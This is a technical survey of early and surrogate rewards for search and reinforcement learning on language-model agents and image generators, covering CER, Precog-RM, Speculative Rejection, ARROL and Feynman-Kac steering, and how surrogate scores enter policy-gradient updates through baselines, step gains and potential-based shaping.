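One finished run is weak evidence of the value of its first 40 steps. The main test of CER is therefore how well it selects runs in a search. Every 20 steps, the search keeps the most promising runs and samples new continuations from them, and at the cut-off it selects one run to finish. In this test, the agent's own model writes the rubric, using lessons that GPT-5.6 Sol drew from earlier runs on related tasks.

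The table shows the percentage of problems solved on a sample of 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks, so one point is one task.

| Cut-off | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|
| One run without selection | 58.5 | 68.1 |
| 20 steps | 63 | 73 |
| 40 steps | 68 | 75 |
| 60 steps | 68 | 76 |
| 80 steps | 69 | 75 |

The first 20 steps are already informative, and results improve little after 40. The 20-step row gives the cleanest evidence about early scoring because the search has not yet branched. Later rows reflect both better scores and the benefit of continuing from good runs.

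Selection with Nemotron at 20 steps solved 64.8% of the 500 tasks and used 84.7% fewer tokens than the best method that read eight complete runs, which solved 63.4%. This is surprising, and the rubrics used to judge complete runs are probably part of the reason. The older ones were often too coarse, and one set gave several runs the same top score on 57% of Nemotron's tasks.

Scores at different cut-offs are not comparable. On one run per task, the average score rose from 0.43 at step 10 to 0.85 at step 100, although the runs and their test results were the same. The judge's confidence rose as it was shown more of each run. The gain in CER score from one step to the next would therefore be a misleading reward, but runs cut at the same step can still be compared.

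### Training on unfinished coding runs

The CER training experiment used three different splits of SWE-bench Verified, each with 250 tasks for training, 50 for validation and 200 for testing. It trained Qwen 3.5 9B with CER and compared the method with TMax, which trains on complete runs and their test results. Before this training, the model solved 44.5% of the test tasks.

| Training | Fold 0 | Mean of three folds |
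|---|---|---|
| TMax, complete runs | 49.7 | 49.7 ± 1.1 |
| Complete runs, update on the first 40 steps only | 49.6 | 49.8 ± 0.8 |
| CER, runs stopped at 40 steps | 52.7 | 51.6 ± 0.9 |

CER beats TMax by 1.9 points on average. This lead is larger than the 1.2-point spread in TMax's results on the three folds, which were 49.7%, 49.1% and 50.3%. The lead was 3.0 points on fold 0, but the means imply that it averaged about 1.4 points on the other two.

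The ranges in the table are 95% intervals for random variation in the test runs. If the errors are independent, the difference is 1.9 ± 1.4 points. These intervals don't include random variation in training, which could only be measured by repeating the training on the same fold. A small real advantage is likely, and stopping at step 40 did no visible harm.

In the middle row, restricting the update to the first 40 steps changed almost nothing, so the improvement must come from the scores. TMax discarded or resampled 34.3% of its groups because all the runs in each group had the same test result, while CER discarded 9.9%.

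The reported 52.7% saving in online tokens compares the two methods after 384 training steps each, counting both the agent's and the judge's tokens. TMax had reached its best average validation score by step 256. CER's score was still rising at step 512, when it had used about as many tokens as TMax had at step 256. The test results come from the checkpoints with the best validation scores, so the saving at those checkpoints is probably much smaller than 52.7% and may be zero.

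The choice of cut-off mattered more than it did in the search. On fold 0, training with runs stopped after 10, 20, 30 and 40 steps gave 48.1%, 48.3%, 49.8% and 52.7%. This fits the agent's behavior, since the median run started testing its edits at step 28, so the first 20 steps given to the judge are mostly exploration. Exploration alone predicts little. Even the share of the correct files that an agent had opened, which requires the reference solution to compute, was a weak predictor of success.

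### What the rubrics carry over

CER needs no test results during training, but its rubrics contain information from earlier test results. Those results came from old runs on the same training tasks, and they determined the weights. A rubric can also come close to stating the solution. For one bug in the Astropy library, a criterion specifies the function to repair and the matrix the code should copy in place of a block of ones.

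This is legitimate, since the test tasks are separate, but it makes the comparison with TMax uneven. CER's agent learns from the judgment of two stronger models and from an archive of verified runs, while TMax's agent learns only from its own test results. The token count also doesn't include building the archive or writing the rubrics.

The search experiment gives a rough idea of how much past runs contribute. Removing lessons from earlier runs lowered the average success rate by 1.3 points on Nemotron and 2.3 points on Qwen 3.6. Scoring each run separately, instead of letting the judge compare runs from the same starting point, lowered it by 4.0 and 3.0 points. In search, comparing current runs therefore helped more than lessons from past runs. The developers did not report the same test for training, where the rubrics draw on past runs more directly.

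### Prototypes of success and failure

Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026), in *Divergent Paths*, predict the result without a language model as judge. Their predictor, Precog-RM, compares an unfinished run with finished runs on the same task:

1. Convert each action of the agent and each response of the environment into a list of 3,072 numbers, using an existing text encoder.
2. Pass these lists through a small trained network and average the outputs, so that the whole run becomes a single point.
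3. Do the same for a few finished runs. The average point of the successful ones is the success prototype, and that of the failed ones is the failure prototype.
4. Compute the new run's distances d_s and d_f to the two prototypes, and estimate the probability of success as exp(−d_s) / (exp(−d_s) + exp(−d_f)).

If a run is 1 unit from the success prototype and 3 units from the failure prototype, its estimated chance of success is 88%. To train the network, Gill and colleagues repeatedly gave it four successful and four failed runs from one task and had it predict the results of other runs on that task. To train it on unfinished runs, they cut those other runs off at a random step.

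The system can stop a run early and record a success if the estimate rises above a threshold θ, or a failure if it falls below 1 − θ. Other runs continue to the end. Gill and colleagues tried this on tasks the network had not seen, from Tau2-Bench (customer service) and BFCLv3 (calls to software functions).

| Benchmark | θ | Runs stopped early | Correct predictions among them | Steps saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
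| Tau2-Bench | 0.9 | 45% | 84% | 20% |
| Tau2-Bench | 0.8 | 69% | 74% | about 40% |
| BFCLv3 | 0.9 | 37% | 90% | 16% |
| BFCLv3 | 0.8 | 56% | 77% | about 30% |

The network is somewhat overconfident. With a threshold of 0.8, every prediction it acts on has a confidence of at least 80%, but only 74% and 77% of these predictions were correct.

On a third benchmark, AgentClinic, where the agent questions a simulated patient and makes a diagnosis, early predictions were close to chance, partly because the result can remain undecided until the end. When Gill and colleagues repeated only the final diagnosis ten times, between 39% and 60% of runs, depending on the model, produced both right and wrong answers, and no predictor could determine in advance which one a particular run would give.

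A network trained on runs by some models worked nearly as well on runs by another model. But on new kinds of tasks, from benchmarks missing from its training data, it did no better than a network with random weights.

### Early stopping during training

Gill and colleagues then used Precog-RM while training Qwen3-8B with GRPO on the retail tasks of Tau2-Bench. Stopped runs received their predicted result as the reward. The finished runs used for the prototypes came either from the training itself or from earlier attempts at the tasks by a larger model, Qwen3-Next-80B. In some settings, four of the 16 runs in each group always continued to the end. The success rates are means over three training runs, with standard deviations.

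| Source of finished runs | θ | Runs always finished | Compute saved | Success on test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No early stopping | | 16 of 16 | | 35.0% ± 3.6 |
| Current training | 0.8 | 4 of 16 | 10.1% | 35.6% ± 2.1 |
| Current training | 0.7 | 4 of 16 | 25.3% | 32.2% ± 2.8 |
| Current training | 0.7 | None | 35.5% | 32.8% ± 6.1 |
| Current training | 0.65 | None | 43.0% | 30.8% ± 3.0 |
| Larger model | 0.8 | None | 47.3% | 31.9% ± 3.7 |
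| Larger model | 0.7 | None | 63.0% | 28.3% ± 3.4 |

The paper highlights a setting that saved 47.3% of the compute. Its average success rate was 3.1 points below that of normal training, which is within one standard deviation, but the standard deviation is large. The untrained model solved 20.8%, so this setting kept 78% of the gain from training. Five of the six settings ended below normal training, and the drop tended to grow with the savings. Only the most cautious setting appears not to have lowered the success rate, and it saved a tenth of the compute. Wrong predictions, including for runs that would have recovered, are a likely cause of the lower success rates.

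The savings also don't account for preparing the network. Gill and colleagues generated 30,000 runs on Tau2-Bench to train and test it, nearly twice the 16,000 in one normal training run here. This preparation is worthwhile only if developers reuse the network, for example to train several models on the same kind of task.

### Tasks that no run has solved

The three approaches need different things from finished runs, and this matters most on tasks that the agent has never solved.

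| | Needed from finished runs | On a task without past successes |
|---|---|---|
| MRT | Nothing, but a checker must be able to score early answers | No progress reward if every forced answer is wrong |
| CER | Test results of earlier runs, to choose and weight criteria | Can still rank new runs, with less evidence for the criteria |
| Precog-RM | At least one success and one failure on the same task | Cannot score the run |

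When a model is forced to answer before it finishes reasoning, the probability it gives the known right answer can show progress even if every sampled answer is wrong. That probability may rise from one in a million to one in a thousand, and methods that use its logarithm reward the rise.

CER can distinguish runs even when their test results are identical. In 43.8% of its training groups, all eight runs would have had the same result, and it still trained on 83.3% of those groups. Some of those groups contained only successful runs, so the 83.3% isn't specific to unsolved tasks. If every earlier run on a task failed completely, the test results also give no reason to prefer one set of weights over another. The ranking then depends on the judge's general knowledge of good programming and on lessons from other tasks, and the tests cannot confirm that it is right.

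Precog-RM has to let every run on such a task continue to the end until one succeeds. If all 16 runs in a group fail, the compute used to finish them is wasted. If a stronger model has solved the task in some runs and failed in others, those runs can supply the two prototypes before the model being trained has succeeded once.

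## Dropping weak candidates before they finish

A search can save computation by using early estimates to stop poor candidates. It starts many candidates, scores them partway through, stops the worst and continues the rest, often in several rounds. When the remaining candidates are complete, it scores them with the final reward and returns the best one.

The surrogate decides only which candidates survive. If it gives too low a score to the candidate that would have won, the search drops that candidate. If it scores a poor candidate too high, the search wastes computation finishing it, but the candidate still gets a low final reward. A bad output can therefore get a good final score only if the final reward itself is flawed.

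How much it matters that we sometimes drop the best candidate depends on what else we could do with the same computation. With enough computation for four full outputs, we could instead start eight, keep the two that score best a third of the way through, and finish those. This takes the same computation, since 8 × 1/3 + 2 × 2/3 = 4. The table gives the average final reward of the chosen output, in standard deviations above the mean, assuming normally distributed scores.

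| Correlation of early and final scores | Reward of the chosen output |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 |
| 0.45 | 1.03 |
| 0.58 | 1.15 |
| 1 | 1.42 |

Choosing the best of four whole outputs gives 1.03, and pruning matches that at a correlation of about 0.45. If the early scores are useless, pruning does much worse because it finishes only two outputs. The toy model of Cheshmi and colleagues predicts a correlation of 0.58 after a third of a text. These figures ignore the computation needed for the early scores.

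### Speculative Rejection

Ordinary best-of-N sampling leaves much of a GPU's memory unused at first, because the memory for each answer grows with its length. Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*, fill this space with extra answers:

1. Start so many answers that the GPU would run out of memory long before they were complete.
2. Generate all of them in parallel until the memory is nearly full.
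3. Score every text so far with an ordinary reward model.
4. Stop the lowest-scoring fraction α, and continue the rest until the memory is nearly full again.
5. Repeat until every surviving answer is complete, and return the one with the highest final reward.

The memory limit sets the cut points. If the GPU has room for 400,000 tokens and α is 0.5, then 4,000 answers fill it at 100 tokens each, the remaining 2,000 at 200, the remaining 1,000 at 400 and the remaining 500 at 800.

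Sun and colleagues motivate the method with 1,000 answers by Llama-3-8B-Instruct to a single prompt. After 256 tokens, the answer that ended up best had a score of 2.92. Stopping every answer below that score would have kept the best one and, by their count, saved about 85.5% of the tokens. But finding this threshold requires finishing all 1,000 answers. The 85.5% figure also seems high. If all the answers reached 256 tokens, they would have to average at least 1,766 tokens for such a saving, so the figure may instead be the share of answers stopped.

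In an appendix, they compute the correlations between early and final scores separately for each of 100 AlpacaFarm prompts, which avoids the distortion from pooling prompts. They plot the Pearson correlations and Kendall's taus and describe the relationship as positive, but don't report averages. The later TreeBoN study, which used a different reward model, found barely any correlation on one AlpacaFarm prompt.

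With the base model Llama-3-8B, Speculative Rejection on one GPU reached a reward that best-of-N would need 16 to 32 GPUs to match at similar speed. One GPU could hold 120 complete answers, so best-of-N would have to choose among roughly 1,900 to 3,800 answers to do as well. The gain in reward is smaller than the difference in hardware suggests, because the best score rises slowly with the number of candidates. If scores were normally distributed, the best of 120 would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 3,840 about 3.6.

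Part of the saving may also come from differences in software, because Speculative Rejection ran on the group's own inference system while best-of-N used a standard library. In another experiment, where the reward was the average log-probability of the text, Sun and colleagues attribute part of an unexpectedly large speedup on Mistral-7B to inefficient code in that library.

The gain was smaller for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose shorter answers reach fewer cut points. GPT-4-Turbo also compared the answers with the best of 120, adjusting for length. The table shows each method's win rate in percent.

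| Language model | Best of 3,840 | Speculative Rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 77.2 | 73.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 57.9 | 77.9 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 54.0 | 58.8 |

The 20-point lead on Llama-3-8B is hard to explain by pruning, because stopping candidates early can't produce a higher reward than finishing the same candidates and choosing the best.

Later methods use other signals or save computation differently. ST-BoN (2025) keeps the answer whose early internal activations agree most with those of the other answers. Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, let every answer finish but decide after a first batch whether to draw a second, based on the best reward so far and how long the first batch took. They note that one could combine their rule with early stopping.

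### The risk of losing the best candidate

Cheshmi and colleagues apply early stopping within each step of a mathematical solution. An ordinary beam search completes N versions of the next step, scores them with a process reward model, and keeps the best quarter. Their method, Early Rejection, scores the N versions after 32, 64 or 128 tokens and completes only the best quarter. It then samples four continuations of each completed step.

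Their bound on the risk of losing the best candidate is (N − 1) · exp(−Δ² / 4σ²), which adds up the chances that each rival overtakes it. With 64 candidates, an expected lead Δ of 0.30 and noise σ of 0.05, the bound is 63 × exp(−9), or about 0.8%. This overstates the risk in this search because the bound counts the best candidate as lost when a single rival overtakes it, even though 16 of the 64 survive.

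It rests on three assumptions:

- Large errors are at least as rare as under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
- The errors of different candidates are independent.
- The expected early scores rank the candidates in the same order as the expected final scores.

The paper states its noise assumption about the final score given the early score, but the proof requires an assumption about how the early score varies around its expected value.

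Independence fails when the scorer has a bias that affects several candidates. If it scores all of them too high by the same amount, the error cancels in the comparison. But if it is biased toward one style of writing, it can score one candidate too high and another too low. In the worst case, this halves the exponent and raises the bound in the example from 0.8% to 70%.

The claim that the risk falls exponentially as the early text gets longer has a similar problem. Suppose each token adds δ to the expected lead and an independent error of size s to the score. After k tokens, the expected lead is kδ and the noise is √k·s, so four times as much text doubles the ratio of lead to noise. But if the scorer also repeats the same error of size c at every token, the noise becomes √(ks² + k²c²), and the ratio can never exceed δ/c, however long the early text is.

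The third assumption fails if good candidates tend to start badly. The bias towards cartoon-like images is one example, and Cheshmi and colleagues mention creative writing and programs that require backtracking.

In their measurements, the correlation between the early score and the score at the end of the step was about 0.78 after 32 tokens and above 0.9 after 64. These figures don't measure how well the early score predicts whether the final answer will be correct.

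The paper reports that Early Rejection reduces computation by a factor of 1.4 to 9 with a 7-billion-parameter judge, without lowering accuracy. The detailed results are more mixed, as these examples with the same judge show.

| Model and task | Beams | Tokens before the cut | Accuracy without early stopping | With early stopping | Reduction in computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, SAT-MATH | 4 | 32 | 37.1% | 30.8% | 5.5× |
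| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH500 | 4 | 128 | 46.2% | 45.5% | 8.4× |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH500 | 64 | 64 | 51.4% | 51.2% | 1.1× |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MATH500 | 64 | 128 | 58.8% | 66.1% | 2.7× |

In the third row, the saving almost disappears. In the first, the search uses far less computation but loses six points of accuracy.

Later cuts often took less total computation, even though every candidate had to generate more tokens first. Cheshmi and colleagues suggest that early cuts let through more weak candidates, which then take a long time to complete. The seven-point gain for Qwen is unexpected, since the theory predicts a small loss at best. This gain would mean that the judge selects better steps from the first 128 tokens than from the complete text.

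### Resampling with correcting weights

Pruning is final, but a method called sequential Monte Carlo can partly correct a wrong early score. Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models*, apply it to images and text under the name Feynman-Kac steering:

1. Start k candidates.
2. At an intermediate step, give each candidate a weight based on its early score.
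3. Draw k candidates from the current ones, with probabilities proportional to their weights. Good candidates may appear several times, and poor ones tend to disappear.
4. Continue every copy with fresh noise, and repeat from step 2.
5. Weight the finished candidates using the final reward.

The weights along each path must multiply to exp(λr), where r is the final reward and λ sets the strength. One way to ensure this is to set each intermediate weight to exp(λ × step gain), where the step gain is the change in surrogate reward since the last scoring. The final weight is exp(λ × (final reward − last surrogate reward)), so the surrogate rewards cancel in the product. With infinitely many candidates, the method therefore samples from the distribution introduced with the soft value, with λ = 1/β, even if the surrogate is wrong.

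Suppose there are 1,000 candidates of type A and 1,000 of type B, and all will finish with a reward of 1. The surrogate wrongly scores A at 2 and B at 0. With λ = 1, resampling leaves about 1,762 of type A and 238 of type B. The final weights are exp(1 − 2) = 0.37 for each A and exp(1 − 0) = 2.72 for each B, so the two types again have equal total weight, about 648 each.

With only two candidates of each type, the correction usually fails. Each draw has an 88% chance of picking an A, so all four survivors are type A about 60% of the time, and the final weights can't restore candidates that have been dropped. Singhal and colleagues highlight results with two to eight candidates, so in practice the surrogate still largely determines which candidates survive.

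Unlike pruning, resampling also creates new continuations of promising candidates, so it can find outputs that none of the original candidates would have become. In one test with a text diffusion model, steering towards toxic language with eight candidates raised the share of toxic outputs from 0.3% to 64.7%. At the original 0.3% rate, eight independent texts would include a toxic one only about 2.4% of the time. On images, Stable Diffusion 2.1 with three candidates matched prompts better on GenEval than a fine-tuned version of the much larger SDXL, and used less computation.

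However, copies of an image all finish identically unless the sampler adds randomness. Guimarães and Perona compared Feynman-Kac steering with their pruning method, using the computation needed for four full images. Steering kept four candidates throughout, while pruning started with eight and reduced them to four and then two. ImageReward guided all three searches in the table.

| Generator | ImageReward, best of 4 | ImageReward, steering | ImageReward, pruning | GenEval, best of 4 | GenEval, steering | GenEval, pruning |
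|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5 | 0.655 | 0.640 | 0.827 | 0.542 | 0.531 | 0.574 |
| SDXL | 1.098 | 1.189 | 1.224 | 0.629 | 0.627 | 0.645 |
| SD 3.5 | 1.336 | 1.294 | 1.380 | 0.747 | 0.742 | 0.747 |

Steering did slightly worse than the best of four on GenEval for every generator, and on ImageReward for two of them. Stable Diffusion 3.5 is a flow model, and Guimarães and Perona report that strong added noise noticeably lowers its image quality. Pruning doesn't need this added noise, and it tries twice as many starting points, which helps because the initial noise largely determines the layout. DOG-Trim, the search with retrained reward models, benefits in the same way.

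Tuning the pruning schedule also takes little compute with deterministic sampling. Each image develops independently of the others, so one can finish a set of images once, save their early scores, and simulate any schedule without running the generator again.

### Keeping informative runs during training

In reinforcement learning, the best candidates alone are not enough. GRPO learns from differences within a group, so it needs failures as well as successes. If each of G runs succeeds with probability p, all of them get the same result with probability

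p^G + (1 − p)^G.

If each run succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that eight runs all succeed or all fail is 0.8% at p = 0.5 but 43% at p = 0.9. Such groups give GRPO no training signal, and Gholipour and colleagues call them degenerate.

Two methods from 2026 use early information to avoid this waste. Both train only on runs with true final rewards, whereas Precog-RM gives stopped runs their predicted result as a reward.

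Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Prune as You Generate*, try to balance correct and incorrect answers within each group. Their method, ARROL, works as follows:

1. Generate 16 answers up to 512 tokens.
2. Score each one with a small network that reads the language model's internal activations. This network learns during training from the final rewards of finished answers.
3. Convert the score into a probability of success, using the results of recent answers with similar scores.
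4. Keep about half of the answers at random, with probabilities chosen to bring the expected share of correct ones close to 50%.
5. Finish the survivors, and compute their advantages from their true rewards.

On an easy problem, ARROL therefore tends to stop answers that look correct. Suppose 12 of 16 answers would be correct. Normal GRPO would give each correct answer an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. If ARROL stops eight correct answers, four correct and four wrong ones remain, with advantages of 1 and −1. The average size of an advantage rises from 0.87 to 1, but the model learns from half as many answers.

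The theory behind the method is weak, and one of its lemmas is false. The lemma is that when the average chance of success is above the target, removing an answer with an above-average chance always brings the average closer to the target. If 16 answers average 0.51 and the target is 0.5, removing one that is certain to succeed lowers the average to 0.477, which is further away. A second result bounds the distance between the actual share of correct answers and the target, but for 16 answers and 95% confidence, the bound is at least 0.35 even with perfect predictions.

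Training was 1.6 to 1.7 times as fast, and average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks rose by 2.3 to 3.0 points. Much of this gain comes from very small tests. For Qwen-3-8B, solving five more problems across two 30-problem AIME competitions accounts for nearly all of the 2.9-point gain.

Comparing ARROL with random pruning shows more clearly what the predictions contribute. On Qwen-3-4B, average accuracy on MATH500 and two other mathematics benchmarks was 47.3% both without pruning and with ARROL, but 45.9% with random pruning. (The paper labels these columns with other benchmarks, but ARROL's scores match its main results on these three.) Correct answers made up 40% of the training groups with ARROL and 32% with random pruning.

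When ARROL kept only a quarter of the answers, the smallest Qwen model trained 2.3 times as fast. Its accuracy was 0.9 points lower than when ARROL kept half, but still about the same as without pruning. Generation speeds up less than the rest of training because every answer must reach 512 tokens before ARROL can drop it.

Choosing answers by their predicted results also changes what training optimizes. *Unbiased Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Group-Based Policy Optimization* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) corrects this by weighting the surviving answers. An answer that survives with probability q gets weight C/q, where C is the share of answers kept. If half of the answers always survive and the other half survive with probability 0.5, the weights are 0.75 and 1.5. On average, the second half then counts as much as it would without pruning. But this method drops answers only after generating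 and scoring them all. ARROL can't use the correction unchanged, because it lacks the rewards of unfinished answers, which are needed to compute the original advantages.

In *Selective Rollout*, Zhai and Wang (2026) predict whether a group will be degenerate without estimating its reward. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text environment, with eight runs per task and up to 30 steps per run. After step 10, their method compares the actions in every pair of runs and computes the average edit distance, which is 0 if all the runs are identical and 1 if they share no actions. If the average is below 0.12, it stops the whole group and leaves it out of the update.

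Identical actions may mean that the agent has mastered the task or that all eight runs are stuck in the same way. Either way, the final rewards will probably be equal. In a sample of 100 groups, 39 were degenerate. The rule stopped 21 groups, 17 of them degenerate. In the four it stopped by mistake, the runs had searched the same drawers in the same order before their results diverged. The rule also missed 15 of the 25 groups in which every run failed, because runs can fail in different ways.

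Over four training runs with different random seeds, the rule reduced training time by 10.7%. The success rate on new tasks was 44.0% with the rule and 41.5% without it, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Zhai and Wang suggest that the difference comes from larger updates. Degenerate groups add nothing to the gradient but still count when the update averages over all runs, and removing some of them made the gradient 16% larger. This explanation is doubtful because the experiments used the AdamW optimizer, which largely cancels a constant change in gradient size.

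## How a surrogate score enters a training update

When a search uses surrogate scores only to drop candidates early, it still selects the winning output by final reward. In training, a surrogate score can also determine how much an update raises or lowers the probability of a choice. Whether errors in the score do harm depends on where it enters the update formula.

Consider one generation step from a state s to the next state s′, in a run that ends with the final reward r(final). A policy-gradient update multiplies the gradient of the step's log-probability by a coefficient. A surrogate V̂ can enter this coefficient in three roles:

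- **Baseline:** r(final) − V̂(s)
- **Step gain:** V̂(s′) − V̂(s)
- **Replacement for the final reward:** V̂(s′)

EGSPO-SA, Kunde and colleagues' method for masked diffusion models, uses the scores of one-step completions as a baseline. MRT rewards improvement from one forced answer to the next. Contextual Early Reward replaces the test result with a judge's score at step 40. ReFL trains on the score of a guess at the final image, made late in generation, instead of the score of the finished image.

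### Why a bad baseline does no harm on average

The baseline adds −V̂(s)·∇ log π(a | s) to the update, where a is the action the generator chose in state s. V̂(s) is already fixed when the generator makes this choice, so it can move outside the average over actions:

E[ V̂(s) · ∇ log π(a | s) ] = V̂(s) · Σ_a π(a | s) · ∇ log π(a | s)

= V̂(s) · Σ_a ∇π(a | s)

= V̂(s) · ∇ Σ_a π(a | s) = V̂(s) · ∇1 = 0.

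The second line holds because the gradient of a logarithm is ∇π/π. The third holds because the probabilities add up to 1 whatever the generator's weights. The baseline therefore does not change the average update, even if V̂ is a random number or the score of an unrelated picture.

*High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) proves a more general version, in which the baseline may depend on every state and action before the current action, but not on the current action or anything after it.

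A trained critic can break this condition. If a developer fits the critic to the final rewards of a batch and then uses it as the baseline for that batch, V̂(s) contains information about what happened after s. In the extreme case, the critic memorizes every reward, all the coefficients become zero, and the generator learns nothing. Schulman and colleagues therefore compute the update with the critic from the previous round.

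### One estimate in three roles

Suppose the generator can choose action a or action b in state s. Action a leads to a state with a true value of 0.8, and b leads to one with a true value of 0.6, so a is better. The surrogate scores these two states 0.3 and 0.5, in the wrong order, and scores s 0.4.

Using the surrogate as a baseline favors a, whose average coefficient is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, compared with 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 for b. Using the step gain favors b, whose gain is 0.5 − 0.4 = +0.1, compared with 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1 for a. Replacing the final reward with the surrogate also favors b, by 0.5 to 0.3.

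Both baseline coefficients are positive, but raising the probability of a lowers that of b, so only the difference between the coefficients matters on average. This example assumes that the generator chooses a and b equally often, that the final reward is 0 or 1, and that a single parameter θ sets the log-odds of a. Sampling a then changes θ by half of a's coefficient, and sampling b changes it by minus half of b's coefficient. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of this change.

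| Coefficient | Average for a | Average for b | Mean change in θ | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final reward alone | 0.8 | 0.6 | +0.05 | 0.42 |
| Final reward minus surrogate (0.4) | 0.4 | 0.2 | +0.05 | 0.27 |
| Final reward minus true value (0.7) | 0.1 | −0.1 | +0.05 | 0.22 |
| Step gain | −0.1 | 0.1 | −0.05 | 0 |
| Replacement | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.05 | 0.20 |

The first three rows have the same mean, consistent with the proof. A good baseline reduces the noise without changing the mean, and even the poor one here helps. With a terrible baseline, the estimate is still correct on average but can be too noisy for practical training. For example, a baseline of 10 would give a standard deviation of 4.7.

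In this example, the step gain has no noise because it doesn't depend on how the generation happens to finish, so every update moves θ the wrong way by the same amount. Using more samples averages out the errors in the baseline form but doesn't correct the step gain.

The step gain and the replacement have the same mean because the V̂(s) in the step gain is a baseline. Subtracting it reduces the noise but can't correct errors in V̂(s′). The average update is exactly right if V̂(s′) is off by the same amount for every state that can follow s, because this shared error also acts as a baseline.

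Without this property, the surrogate must at least rank the next states correctly. With two possible actions, a correct ranking is enough to move the update in the right direction. With three or more, the update can still lower the average true reward. Suppose a generator chooses among three actions with probabilities of 10%, 80% and 10%. Their true values are 0, 0.9 and 1, and their surrogate scores are 0, 0.1 and 1. If each action has its own parameter, a small update takes probability from the second action, which is nearly as good as the best, and gives some of it to the worst and the rest to the best. The average true reward falls at first. Repeated updates should still end at the best action, because it also has the highest surrogate score.

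### Crediting a step with later gains

The gains can be made safe by adding them up. Let a run pass through the states s_t, s_{t+1} and so on to s_T, and give the finished output its true score, V̂(s_T) = r(final). The gains from step t onward then add up to

[V̂(s_{t+1}) − V̂(s_t)] + [V̂(s_{t+2}) − V̂(s_{t+1})] + … + [r(final) − V̂(s_{T−1})] = r(final) − V̂(s_t).

Suppose each step is credited with its own gain plus all later gains. Every intermediate score after the step is then added once and subtracted once, so the only intermediate score left in the sum is the one before the step. This is the baseline form, so the same guarantee holds.

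Suppose the run in the example ends one step after a or b. The last gain is then 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 on average after a and 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 after b. Adding the first gain gives 0.4 for a and 0.2 for b, as before. The last gain corrects the surrogate's mistake only if the earlier step receives credit for it.

Generalized advantage estimation, the method of Schulman and colleagues, gives partial credit for later gains. Without discounting of the reward itself, the advantage is

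Â_t = gain_t + λ · gain_{t+1} + λ² · gain_{t+2} + …,

where λ lies between 0 and 1. A λ of 0 gives the step gain and a λ of 1 gives the baseline form. In between, a lower λ reduces noise but keeps more of the surrogate's errors. In the example, a scores −0.1 + 0.5λ and b scores 0.1 + 0.1λ, so the update favors a only if λ is above 0.5.

A common starting point is λ = 0.95, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Even at this value, the weights shrink quickly over a long run. If the surrogate kept its wrong scores for a and b until the end, the update would favor the right action only if the correction came within 13 steps. An error in scoring the opening of a long answer could last for hundreds of tokens.

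Schulman and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots and found the bias of the plain step gain "prohibitively large". A two-legged robot learned to walk best with λ between 0.96 and 0.99. They also cite work from the same period in which carefully tuned one-step estimates succeeded, though on control problems with far fewer dimensions.

### Potential-based reward shaping

An older result applies when developers add a surrogate's gains to the reward. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) studied reward shaping, the practice of giving an agent extra rewards along the way to speed up learning. Poorly chosen extra rewards can teach the wrong behavior. For instance, an agent that gets a bonus for reaching a promising state, and loses nothing by leaving it, may leave and return repeatedly to collect the bonus.

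Ng and colleagues showed that an extra reward leaves the best policy unchanged if it has the form

F(s, s′) = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s),

where Φ, the potential, is any function of the state and γ is the discount factor. They also showed that no other form is safe in every environment. With this form, moving away from a promising state costs as much as moving to it earned, apart from discounting. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, converted bonuses for exploration into this form, which kept an agent from settling on a worse policy in two small test environments.

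A surrogate can serve as the potential. With γ = 1, the extra rewards cancel as in the sum above, and the shaped total for a run is

r(final) + Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0).

The last term doesn't change which behavior is best, because every run for a prompt starts from the same s_0 or from a state drawn before the generator acts. But the generator's actions influence which final state s_T it reaches, so the potential there can change which behavior is best. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows that the potential must therefore be zero wherever a run ends. In one example, an agent can end in a state with reward 0 and potential 1,000 or in one with reward 100 and potential 10. If the starting potential is 0, the shaped totals are 1,000 and 110, so the agent learns to choose the worse ending. Setting both final potentials to zero restores the totals to 0 and 100.

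The sum of gains in the previous part meets this condition. Its last term, r(final) − V̂(s_{T−1}), is the true reward plus a change in potential from V̂(s_{T−1}) to 0. The condition fails if a developer adds the surrogate's score of the finished output to the final reward. Suppose two finished programs have true rewards of 0.8 and 0.6, but the surrogate scores them 0.3 and 0.7. Their totals are then 1.1 and 1.3, so the worse program gets the higher one.

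Grześ also points out that cutting a run off after a fixed number of steps creates a final state, which is why shaping can't protect a method that trains on stopped runs. If a run stops at step 40 without a true reward, setting the potential there to zero removes every difference between the runs, while leaving it at V̂(s_40) makes the surrogate the objective. The guarantee also covers only methods that maximize the whole shaped total, not updates that credit each step with only its own extra reward.

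### Stepwise-Flow-GRPO

*Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (Savani, Kveton and colleagues, 2026) trains an image generator with step gains to address a weakness of Flow-GRPO, which gives every step in a run the same advantage. If an early step draws an object in the wrong color and later steps repair it, a good final score rewards the mistake along with the repair. In one pair of runs, the scores of the predicted images dipped at different steps, although both runs finished with about the same reward.

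Stepwise-Flow-GRPO works as follows:

1. Draw one initial noise for a prompt and start a group of runs from it. Randomness in the sampler makes the runs differ.
2. Generate each image in 10 steps.
3. From each noisy state, finish the image in five deterministic substeps and score the result.
4. Compute the gain of each step, which is the score after it minus the score before it.
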